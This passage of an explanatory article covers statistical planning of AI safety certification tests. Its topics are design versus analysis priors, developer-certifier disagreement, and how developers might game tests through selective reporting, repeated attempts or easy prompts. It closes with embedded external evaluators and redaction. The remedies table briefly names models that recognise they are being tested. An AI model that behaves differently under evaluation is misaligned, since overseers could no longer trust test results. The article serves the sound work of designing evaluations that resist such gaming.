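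0.95 × P(pass) ≤ P(pass and θ ≤ θ0) ≤ P(θ ≤ θ0)

Dividing by 0.95 gives

P(pass) ≤ P(θ ≤ θ0) / 0.95

All these probabilities are the certifier's. The bound holds for a test of any size, and for tests run in stages, because it requires only that the certifier be at least 95% sure whenever it passes a system.

Under the uniform prior, P(θ ≤ θ0) is 1%, so the certifier's probability of a pass can't exceed 1.05%. For the plan (627, 2), it is 3/628, or about 0.5%, because the uniform prior makes every number of failures from 0 to 627 equally likely, and three of those 628 results lead to a pass. The developer's probability of a pass is 94.3%, almost 200 times as high.

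Eaton and colleagues split the probability of success into correct and false passes, which helps explain the gap. The certifier gives a system that meets the threshold a 47% chance of passing, and one that doesn't a 0.01% chance. It considers the test fairly good at recognising safe systems, but expects hardly any systems to be safe. The developer gives a safe system a 94.3% chance of passing because it expects a failure rate near 0.1%, while the certifier thinks all rates between 0 and 1% are equally likely.

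The bound can also show that a certifier's prior conflicts with its past results. To expect at least half of such tests to end in a pass, the certifier must start out at least 47.5% confident that the typical system is good enough. If it has passed six of the last ten systems and still gives each system a 1% chance of being good enough, its prior doesn't describe the systems that developers submit.

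### Belief or convention

A certifier that sincerely holds the uniform prior must believe the developer's test is almost certain to fail. If the certifier expects otherwise, it is applying the prior as a fixed convention without believing it.

Betting is one way to find out which. Singpurwalla uses the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea that a person who states a probability should be willing to bet at the corresponding odds and let the opponent choose the side. The uniform prior gives an even chance that at least three of the first five trials will fail, but hardly anyone at a certification body would bet on that at even odds for a commercial chatbot.

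Singpurwalla extends the idea to test how strongly a manufacturer believes its own forecast. A consumer who doubts the forecast pays a stake and chooses a payoff for each possible result. The average payoff, calculated from the manufacturer's forecast, must equal the stake. The actual payoff divided by the stake measures the evidence against the forecast.

The certifier could place such a bet against the developer by setting the payoff for each result to its own probability of that result divided by the developer's. It would lose more than 99% of its stake if none of the 627 trials failed, and it would profit only if at least seven failed. Using the uniform prior, the certifier puts its chance of winning at 98.9%, while the developer puts it at 0.12%. If both are sincere, both should be eager to bet.

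The uniform prior is even harder to treat as a belief if both parties are assumed to have seen the same data. If the certifier has seen 998 clean internal trials and thinks they are representative, it should hold the developer's Beta(1, 999) too. It can honestly hold something close to the uniform prior only if it thinks those trials are almost no evidence of how the system will perform under the certifier's own protocol.

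A more realistic certifier might count each internal trial as a tenth of a new one, which gives a prior of about Beta(1, 101). It would then give the system a 64% chance of meeting the threshold and a 36% chance of passing the plan (627, 2). It could still use the uniform prior as its official standard, because that standard limits the chance of passing a system at the threshold to about 5%. The developer's belief, the certifier's belief and the conventional analysis prior would then be three separate distributions. "95% posterior probability" would describe the official standard rather than the certifier's own confidence, which would be 98.2% after 298 clean trials.

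### Who pays for the trials

When the developer pays for the test, it makes sense to base n on the developer's belief. If the certifier or a public body pays, n should depend on that payer's belief, and mistaking a conventional prior for a belief becomes expensive.

Suppose, as before, that a trial costs $20 and a wrong pass is 19 times as bad as a needless delay. Suppose also that the certifier values avoiding a needless delay at $1 million. The plan (627, 2) costs $12,540. Under the uniform prior, its expected benefit to the certifier is about $2,700, so the certifier would refuse to pay for it. Even a perfect test would be worth at most $10,000, because the uniform prior gives only a 1% chance that the system is safe. Under the more believable Beta(1, 101) prior, the plan's expected benefit is about $298,000.

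The certifier refuses only if it must pay for all 627 trials. If the test stops at the third failure, a certifier with the uniform prior expects it to last about 19 trials and cost about $370, which it would gladly pay for a small chance of discovering a safe system. So a certifier with this prior can still find a test worth running, even though it expects nearly all tests to end almost at once.

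If the parties share the cost, each should use its own belief to decide whether its share is worth paying. They don't have to agree on the probability of a pass. A developer that sees a 94% chance of a pass and a certifier that sees a 36% chance can each find it worthwhile to pay half of the $12,540 cost.

### Testing to persuade someone else

Statisticians worked on this problem before anyone called it assurance. Lindley and Singpurwalla (1991), in *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries*, consider a consumer who must choose between two actions and a manufacturer who disagrees with the consumer about the quantity the choice depends on. Hoping to change the consumer's decision, the manufacturer offers to run an agreed type of experiment and must decide how large to make it.

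For each sample size, the manufacturer finds the results that would persuade the consumer, uses its own prior to calculate how likely they are, and weighs the benefit against the cost. This kind of calculation produced the earlier plan of 1,311 trials for a certification worth $1 million.

Sometimes the best choice is not to test. If certification is worth only $10,000, committing to 298 trials costs $5,960. A developer with the prior Beta(1, 999) has a 77% chance of passing with (298, 0), so it gains about $1,700 on average. A developer with the more pessimistic prior Beta(1, 332) has a 53% chance and loses about $700 on average.

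The manufacturer's aim also matters. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) reworks the 1991 problem for a manufacturer that wants the consumer to make the right decision, even if that means rejecting a bad lot. The manufacturer thinks the lot is 60% likely to be good and can make up to 30 inspections, each of which destroys eight units. The consumer is more sceptical and loses four times as much from a false acceptance as from a false rejection, so it accepts only if it is at least 80% sure the lot is good. After each inspection, the manufacturer can calculate its expected loss from stopping and letting the consumer decide. Ordinary assurance counts every pass as a success, so it suits an AI developer that only wants the certificate. A developer that fears the consequences of releasing an unsafe system should plan its evaluation using expected loss instead.

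Even parties with the same aim can need a larger sample when their priors differ. Etzioni and Kadane (1993), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Another's Analysis*, study experiments that one party designs and another analyses. Both lose equally from a bad estimate but may hold different priors, so the designer has to allow for an analyst's prior that it considers mistaken.

In the running example, suppose both parties want an accurate estimate of the failure rate. After y failures in n trials, the certifier's uniform prior gives an estimate of (y + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.33% after 300 clean trials. The developer expects a rate of about 0.1%, so it thinks the certifier's estimate after 300 trials will typically be off by 0.38 percentage points. The developer calculates that the certifier needs about 1,600 trials to match the accuracy of the estimate the developer already has.

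A developer may also have to satisfy several people with different priors, such as the members of a certification board or regulators in different countries. In *Towards agreement*, Burt looks for a sample size that gives a high chance, under the experimenter's own prior, that every Bayesian in a class will reach the correct decision.

Suppose one regulator uses the uniform prior and a second uses the sceptical Beta(2, 34.9). The second regulator is always at least as strict, allowing no failures in 437 trials, one in 592 and two in 738. A developer that wants a 90% chance of satisfying both needs 738 trials, which give it a 92.3% chance. It would need only 627 to satisfy the first regulator alone.

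Burt found that extra data can make agreement less likely, and that happens here. If testing continues past 866 trials, the chance that both regulators pass the system falls just below 90%. It recovers at 877, where the sceptic begins to allow a third failure. Burt therefore looks for the smallest sample size beyond which the chance never drops below the target, which here is 877. If the class of priors is too broad, no such sample size exists. For example, the earlier conservative calculations showed that no test can satisfy every prior that gives the system a 5% chance of meeting the threshold.

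### When the developer doesn't know the analysis prior

These calculations assume that the developer knows how the certifier will decide. *Adversarial Life Testing* (Lindley and Singpurwalla, 1993) makes a similar assumption explicit by requiring the manufacturer to know the consumer's criteria for accepting and rejecting. It lets the two have different priors, whereas earlier Bayesian methods for testing how long products last had assumed that they share one.

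Wilson and Farrow drop that requirement by averaging over the analysis priors that the certifier might use, as described earlier. If prior m has probability qm and would allow cm failures in n trials, the assurance is

Assurance = Σ qm × P(Y ≤ cm)

where the developer calculates each P(Y ≤ cm) under its design prior.

For example, suppose the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the certifier will use the uniform prior and a 30% chance that it will use Beta(2, 34.9). With 627 trials, the first allows two failures and the second allows one. The assurance is

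0.7 × 94.3% + 0.3 × 85.1% = 91.5%

With 772 trials, the two priors allow three failures and two, and the assurance is 95.0%.

The formula above is correct, but a shortcut that Wilson and Farrow also print has a mistake. It multiplies the probability of each number of failures by the chance that the certifier allows at most that many, when it should be at least that many. For 627 trials, the printed version would give an assurance of 16% instead of 91.5%.

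*Bayesian reliability acceptance sampling plan with optional warranty under hybrid censoring* (2024) also treats the consumer's preferences as uncertain. The manufacturer knows the general form of the consumer's prior and utility function but not their parameters, so it estimates the probability that the consumer will accept the goods as they are, accept them with a warranty or reject them. An AI developer could use the same approach if the certifier might grant approval with conditions, such as extra monitoring.

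If the certifier publishes its pass rule before the test, the developer can plan from the number of failures allowed at each n, without knowing which prior produced the rule. If there is no fixed rule, the two may have to negotiate. *Adversarial life testing* (Rufo, Martín and Pérez, 2014) models such a negotiation, in which a manufacturer and a consumer use their own information to decide together whether to accept a batch.

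### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials separates the design prior from the analysis prior. It recommends that sponsors specify the analysis prior in advance. If the right prior were completely clear, sponsors could use the analysis prior for planning too, but the FDA expects a range of plausible design priors in practice and says sponsors should also consider pessimistic ones.

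The separation matters most for trials that don't have to meet the usual limit on false positives. Ji (2026) explains in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that the sponsor and the FDA must agree to this exemption, and may then judge the trial by its assurance and its probability of a correct decision.

The guidance is non-binding. Comments were due by March 13, 2026, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), and Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still described it as a draft on June 5.

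One of the FDA's suggestions would suit AI certification well. A sponsor can calculate the results of its plan under several design priors, to show that wrong decisions are rare even when the design and analysis priors don't match. The table does this for the plan (627, 2), judged throughout with the uniform prior:

| Design prior | Probability that θ is at most 1% | Probability of a pass | Probability of a false certification |
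|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 999), the developer's | 99.996% | 94.3% | 0.0001% |
| Beta(1, 332), a pessimistic engineer's | 96.4% | 72.1% | 0.07% |
| Beta(1, 49), mean of 2% | 38.9% | 20.2% | 0.3% |
| Beta(1, 1), the certifier's | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| All probability just above 1% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The developer's chance of passing depends heavily on the design prior, but the probability of a false certification is at most 5.0% under any design prior, because a system above the threshold has at most a 5.0% chance of passing. The certifier can therefore accept the plan without settling who is right about θ. The last column shows false certifications as a share of all systems tested. Their share of the systems that pass can be much larger, and in the last row it is 100%.

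### When the parties disagree about the model

Everything so far assumes that the parties agree on how θ produces the results. Lindley and Singpurwalla's adversaries share a statistical model, as do the manufacturer and consumer in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*. The FDA lists a data model that fits adequately among the conditions for accurate conclusions. In AI testing, the parties may well disagree about the model too.

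Suppose evaluators sample ten responses to each of 91 prompts and find three harmful responses. The developer believes all 910 responses are independent. The certifier believes responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, and it allows at most two failing prompts. The certifier passes the system if all three harmful responses came from one prompt, but not if they came from three different prompts.

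Someone who believes the responses are independent will treat the two results as the same evidence, three failures in 910 trials. With the uniform prior, the system passes either way. A different prior on θ could make the verdict stricter or more lenient, but it couldn't make the verdict depend on which prompts failed, so two priors on θ can't represent this disagreement.

The developer can still plan by using its own model to predict the data and the certifier's to judge them. If it believes the responses are independent, it would calculate an 89.4% chance of finding at most two failing prompts. If it mistakenly assumed that the certifier also treated the responses as independent, it would expect the certifier to allow three harmful responses and would calculate an assurance of 94.9%.

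The parties can design the test to remove this disagreement. If they draw each prompt independently and at random from the agreed source, and take one response to each in a fresh session, the binomial formula applies whatever they believe about clustering. If they disagree about the judge's accuracy, they can have people check a sample of its verdicts.

No such design settles a disagreement about what the test leaves out. Suppose the developer is certain that the prompts cover everything that matters in deployment, while the certifier thinks there is a 6% chance that they miss a type of request, which, as before, caps its confidence at 94%. After 100,000 clean trials, the developer would be almost certain that the system meets the threshold in deployment, but the certifier would still refuse to pass it.

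## When the developer has private information or reason to mislead

So far we have assumed that both parties state their real beliefs and see the same records. In practice, a developer knows much more about its system than the certifier does and may benefit from withholding some of that knowledge. The two-prior method protects the certifier from a developer's optimism because the design prior never enters the verdict, but a developer can still affect the verdict by influencing the data.

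### Submission as evidence

A developer may be optimistic because of its internal tests. If the certifier ignores those tests, the developer has to pay to collect similar evidence twice, so the certifier should ask for the results and decide how much weight to give them.

If the developer won't share its results, the certifier can still learn something from the decision to submit. Suppose half of all systems fail 0.1% of the time and the other half fail 2% of the time. Each developer privately runs 100 trials and submits its system only if none fails. A good system gets through with probability 0.999^100, or 90.5%, and a bad one with probability 0.98^100, or 13.3%. The share of good systems among those submitted is therefore

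0.905 / (0.905 + 0.133) = 87%

The certifier should raise its probability from 50% to 87% before running any trials of its own. The size of the increase depends on the developers' private rule:

| Private rule | Good systems submitted | Bad systems submitted | Chance that a submitted system is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Run up to five batches of 100, submit if any is clean | almost 100% | 51% | 66% |
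| Run 100 trials, submit if at most one fails | 99.5% | 40% | 71% |
| Run 100 trials, submit if none fails | 90% | 13% | 87% |

A certifier that assumes the last rule when developers are really following the second will be far too confident.

If developers can disclose their test results, the certifier can tell which systems had failures. Under the third rule, the certifier gives every submitted system a 71% chance of being good. If it could see the results, it would raise that to 87% for a system with no failures and lower it to 25% for a system with one. Developers with no failures therefore want to show their results, and once they do, the certifier can infer that a developer that withholds its results had a failure. This works only if the certifier knows that the tests took place and can check the count.

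Once the certifier has the full results, the developer's decision to submit adds no evidence, because it was based on those results. Counting both would use the same evidence twice.

### Repeated attempts and selective reporting

A system exactly at the threshold has about a 5% chance of passing the plan (298, 0). If the developer can take the test ten times and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is

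1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

A developer may also be able to afford to abandon each attempt at the first failure and start again until one succeeds. With a failure rate of 1%, it would need about 1,900 trials on average to get a clean run of 298, at a total cost of $38,000 if each trial costs $20. With a failure rate of 2%, it would need about 20,500 trials, or $411,000. If certification is worth $1 million, the developer would profit on average in either case.

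Pooling all the attempts corrects this. Ten full attempts make 2,980 trials, and the certifier with the uniform prior allows at most 20 failures among them. A system at the threshold would have about 30 failures on average and about a 4% chance of passing. Suppose instead that the developer stopped each of nine attempts at its first failure, after 760 trials in total, and then ran 298 trials without a failure. A certifier that sees only the last run is 95% sure that the system meets the threshold, but one that sees all nine failures in 1,058 trials is only 61% sure.

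If the developer can stop as soon as the pooled results are good enough, each attempt is an interim look at a single staged test, so the certifier needs one of the stricter boundaries described earlier.

Pooling is harder when the developer changes the system between attempts. Failures of an old version may be weak evidence about a repaired one, but a developer could also make a trivial change and ask the certifier to ignore the earlier trials. The certifier can count old trials at a fraction of their weight, as a power prior does, and ask for evidence that the repair worked before reducing that fraction.

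Choosing the best of ten versions by internal testing does no harm if the developer then submits that version once for a fresh test and deploys it. But the certificate doesn't cover the other versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release misses risks from models that a company already uses internally.

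Control over the prompts can matter even more than extra attempts. Suppose the system fails 5% of the time on a difficult fifth of requests and 0.1% of the time on the rest, for an overall failure rate of 1.08%. With representative prompts, it has a 4% chance of passing the plan (298, 0). If the developer leaves out the difficult fifth, the chance rises to 74%, and no amount of pooling will reveal the omission.

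### Choosing a sample size to persuade

*Optimal sample sizes and statistical decision rules* (Patil and Salant, 2024) studies a designer who wants a decision maker to take an action and controls only the number of trials, n. The decision maker estimates the success rate from the results and acts if the estimate is at least t. The designer averages the chance of persuasion over its own prior, as in an assurance calculation, and chooses the n with the highest average.

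The best n depends on the shape of the designer's prior. If low success rates seem more likely than high ones, the best n is 1/t rounded down, where t is the required success rate. This is the largest n at which a single success is persuasive. If the prior density rises with the success rate, but ever more slowly, and t is above one half, the best n is the largest odd number no greater than 1/(2t − 1), and a simple majority of successes is then enough. For a required success rate of 99%, both formulas give one trial, and if it succeeds, the estimated success rate is 100%.

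The sharply peaked priors in the running example don't satisfy either condition, but some developers would face the same temptation. A developer with the prior Beta(1, 49), whose mean failure rate is 2%, has a 98% chance of passing a single-trial test but a 39% chance of passing a test long enough to reveal the true rate. The confident developer with Beta(1, 999) has a 99.9% chance of passing the single-trial test and a 99.996% chance of passing the long one, so it has a slight reason to prefer the long test.

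Giving the certifier a prior doesn't solve the problem if the certifier judges by its average estimate of the failure rate. When both parties hold the uniform prior, Patil and Salant's result implies a test of 98 trials, all of which must be clean. A system with a failure rate of 1% would pass this test 37% of the time. The pass rule in the running example is much harder to exploit because it requires 95% confidence, so no system can pass with fewer than 298 trials.

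The developer's choice between longer and shorter plans can still reveal something about its private information. A system with a 0.1% failure rate is much more likely to pass under (627, 2) than under (298, 0), while a system with a 2% rate is slightly more likely to pass under the smaller plan. A certifier might therefore take a small n as a sign that the developer privately doubts its system, although it could also mean that the developer has little money.

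*Persuading Statisticians* (Patil and Salant, 2020), an earlier version of the work, considers a designer who doesn't want its choice of n to reveal its beliefs, and also examines the effect of a minimum sample size. If the designer thinks low success rates are more likely and t is above one half, its best n is at most about twice the minimum, and may be the minimum itself. A certifier that sets a minimum should therefore choose one it would accept as the actual sample size.

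The model fits a developer that cares only about passing and sets the sample size of its own test. Its assumption that the decision maker sees every result fits less well, because a developer that can hide failed attempts doesn't need to manipulate the sample size.

### Making a bluff unprofitable

A different line of work asks how strict a test must be to keep bad products from applying. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, assumes that applicants profit from approval even if their product is harmful, know something about its quality that the regulator doesn't, and pay for the data in advance. If a test costs C, approval is worth R, and a bad product passes with probability α, applying with a bad product gains αR − C on average. The applicant should stay away if

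α ≤ C/R

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, shows that a regulator can screen out every unwanted applicant by committing to a test at this level. He puts the level for an average late-stage drug trial at about 15%, looser than the usual 5%.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a $10 million trial in which 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones win approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective. The certifier's belief about the systems it receives therefore depends partly on its own rule, because the rule affects who applies.

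AI trials are cheap compared with what certification may be worth, so the level α has to be well below 5%. If 298 trials cost $5,960 and a pass is worth $1 million, α should be at most 0.6%. A developer that abandons the test at the first failure spends even less. If its system has a failure rate of 1%, it pays less than $2,000 on average, and the certifier has to require 619 clean trials to make submitting that system unprofitable. If a pass is worth $1 billion, the requirement rises only to 1,306 trials, but a system with a failure rate of 0.1% would then pass just 27% of the time. A longer test that allows some failures would pass good systems more often.

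A fee can have the same effect without making the test stricter. At a failure rate of 1%, each attempt at (298, 0) has an expected benefit of about $50,000 and costs about $1,900 in trials. A non-refundable fee of $50,000 turns this expected gain into a loss. It also deters repeated attempts, because the developer would need about twenty on average to pass and would pay about $1 million in fees. A developer with a failure rate of 0.1% would still pay the fee, since it has a 74% chance of passing.

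Bates and colleagues also consider approvals whose value grows with the evidence, which they measure with e-values. An e-value averages at most 1 when the product is bad, so if the applicant's permitted profit is its testing cost multiplied by an e-value, a bad product earns back no more than its cost on average. The likelihood ratio from the sequential test described earlier is an e-value. A developer that committed $12,540 to 627 trials and had no failures would reach a ratio of about 291 and be permitted a profit of up to $3.7 million. A certifier could apply this idea by limiting the number of users at first. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to experiments that change as results arrive, with a regulator that decides how widely a treatment may be sold.

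The weak point is the assumption that applicants know how good their products are. If testing cost $300,000 and a pass was worth $1 million, the formula would let a bad system pass 30% of the time, because it assumes no one with a bad system would apply. A developer that honestly overestimates its system would apply anyway. Bates and colleagues also rule out hidden actions that affect the test result, but an AI developer might train its model on the test prompts. The certifier needs to know what a pass is worth, which perhaps only the developer knows.

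The same reasoning helps when a developer wants certificates for several behaviours at once. According to *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026), a regulator needs to correct for the number of claims to the extent that research costs stay fixed as claims are added. If costs rise in proportion to the number of claims, the regulator doesn't need to correct. Red-team evaluations probably fall between these two cases, because a team can reuse some of the tools it built for one behaviour when it tests the next.

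### Who controls the research

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) compares ways of dividing control between an informer, who pays for research and always wants approval, and an evaluator, who wants to approve only good products. Both start with the same estimate of the probability that the product is good, and all results are public. Research continues until that probability is high enough for approval or so low that the informer gives up.

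If the informer decides when to stop and can make only one request, it stops at the belief where the evaluator is just willing to approve. In the running example that is 95%, where a certifier with a loss ratio of 19 expects to gain

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0

measured in needless delays avoided. A developer that always stops there takes the whole benefit of the test. A pass at 97% would be worth 0.40 to the certifier.

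An evaluator that can always ask for more evidence will demand a higher standard, because it doesn't pay for the research. The informer then faces a longer and less promising search, so it gives up sooner. An evaluator that can commit to a standard in advance should choose a more lenient one, to keep the informer from giving up. Henry and Ottaviani show that this commitment leaves both parties better off than when neither can commit. For AI certification, this supports publishing the pass rule before the test and not asking for more prompts afterwards.

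Whether the developer should control the research instead depends on the expense of research and the harm from delay. If research is free and delay harmless, a committed evaluator always reaches the right decision, while developer control leads to too many bad products being approved. When research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, developer control can be better for society, because the evaluator ignores the developer's costs and demands too much research. The case for developer control seems weaker for cheap prompts than for expensive red-team campaigns, and it leaves out harm to anyone other than the developer and the evaluator.

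The assumptions of a shared starting belief and public results don't fit a developer with private test records. An earlier draft, *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2014), also allows the informer to withhold information.

### Comparing the remedies

The problems have different remedies:

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of all tests | Repeated attempts and unreported failures | Unrepresentative prompts |
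| Prompts drawn by the certifier | Easy prompts and training on the test | Models that recognise a test |
| Disclosure of internal results | The certifier's lack of evidence | Records that are missing or misleading |
| Fees | Bluffing and repeated attempts | Honest overconfidence |
| Scored predictions | Exaggerated forecasts | Lies worth more than the penalty |
| Minimum n set by the certifier | Tests too small to expose bad systems | Selective reporting |

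Registration has to cover every certifier, or a developer could make ten attempts by going to ten certifiers. Registering private rehearsals matters less, because rehearsing doesn't change an unaltered system's chance of passing if the certifier draws fresh prompts. The rehearsal results would still be useful evidence, though. Registration and fresh prompts seem the most important pair of safeguards, because each covers a gap the other leaves.

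Fees can replace part of a registry, but they shouldn't go to the certifier. A certifier that earned $50,000 from every attempt would have a reason to accept attempts that had little chance of passing. A minimum n adds little to a pass rule that already requires 298 trials, unless the certifier wants fewer false passes than that rule allows.

Scored predictions can show whether a developer's stated design prior is sincere. Suppose it pays a $10,000 deposit, forecasts its chance of passing, and gets back

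$10,000 × [1 − (forecast − result)²]

where the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The developer expects the largest refund if it reports its real belief. If it believes 72% and reports 94%, it loses an extra $484 on average. That may be enough when the forecast has no effect on the verdict, but not if a higher forecast makes a $1 million certificate easier to get. Keeping the design prior out of the verdict therefore makes it cheaper to get an honest one.

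*Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) studies the harder case in which a developer states the effect it expects before the experiment, and its reward depends on both that claim and the evidence. The aim is to design a contract that makes truthful claims worthwhile without letting developers of ineffective technologies profit on average.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

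The embedded evaluators of 2026 mainly address the problem of developers withholding information. METR's team could search for evidence that Anthropic would not have volunteered. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

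Anthropic's August 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up its research shows why access to private records matters. Publicly, Anthropic said that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement gave outsiders little idea of how close the estimate was to two.

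*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can, however, redact the evidence behind them. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove information that could help other AI developers. If that is the only reason for a redaction, readers learn nothing about risk from it. If a company is more likely to redact bad news, readers should count a redaction against the company, just as a certifier should count silence about internal tests. METR is allowed to say whether its findings depend significantly on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing, though they can't weigh it themselves.

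At OpenAI, the assessors work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays, and its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but, like NPR, finds the access narrower than Altman had promised. Like a selective choice of prompts, a limited scope can hide evidence, because an assessor can't report failures in records it never sees.

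For a numerical certificate, the evaluator would need access to the log of every official attempt and the right to draw the prompts. Redaction would then do less damage if the evaluator gave the verdict itself after seeing the failure count, the number of trials and the attempts the developer abandoned.
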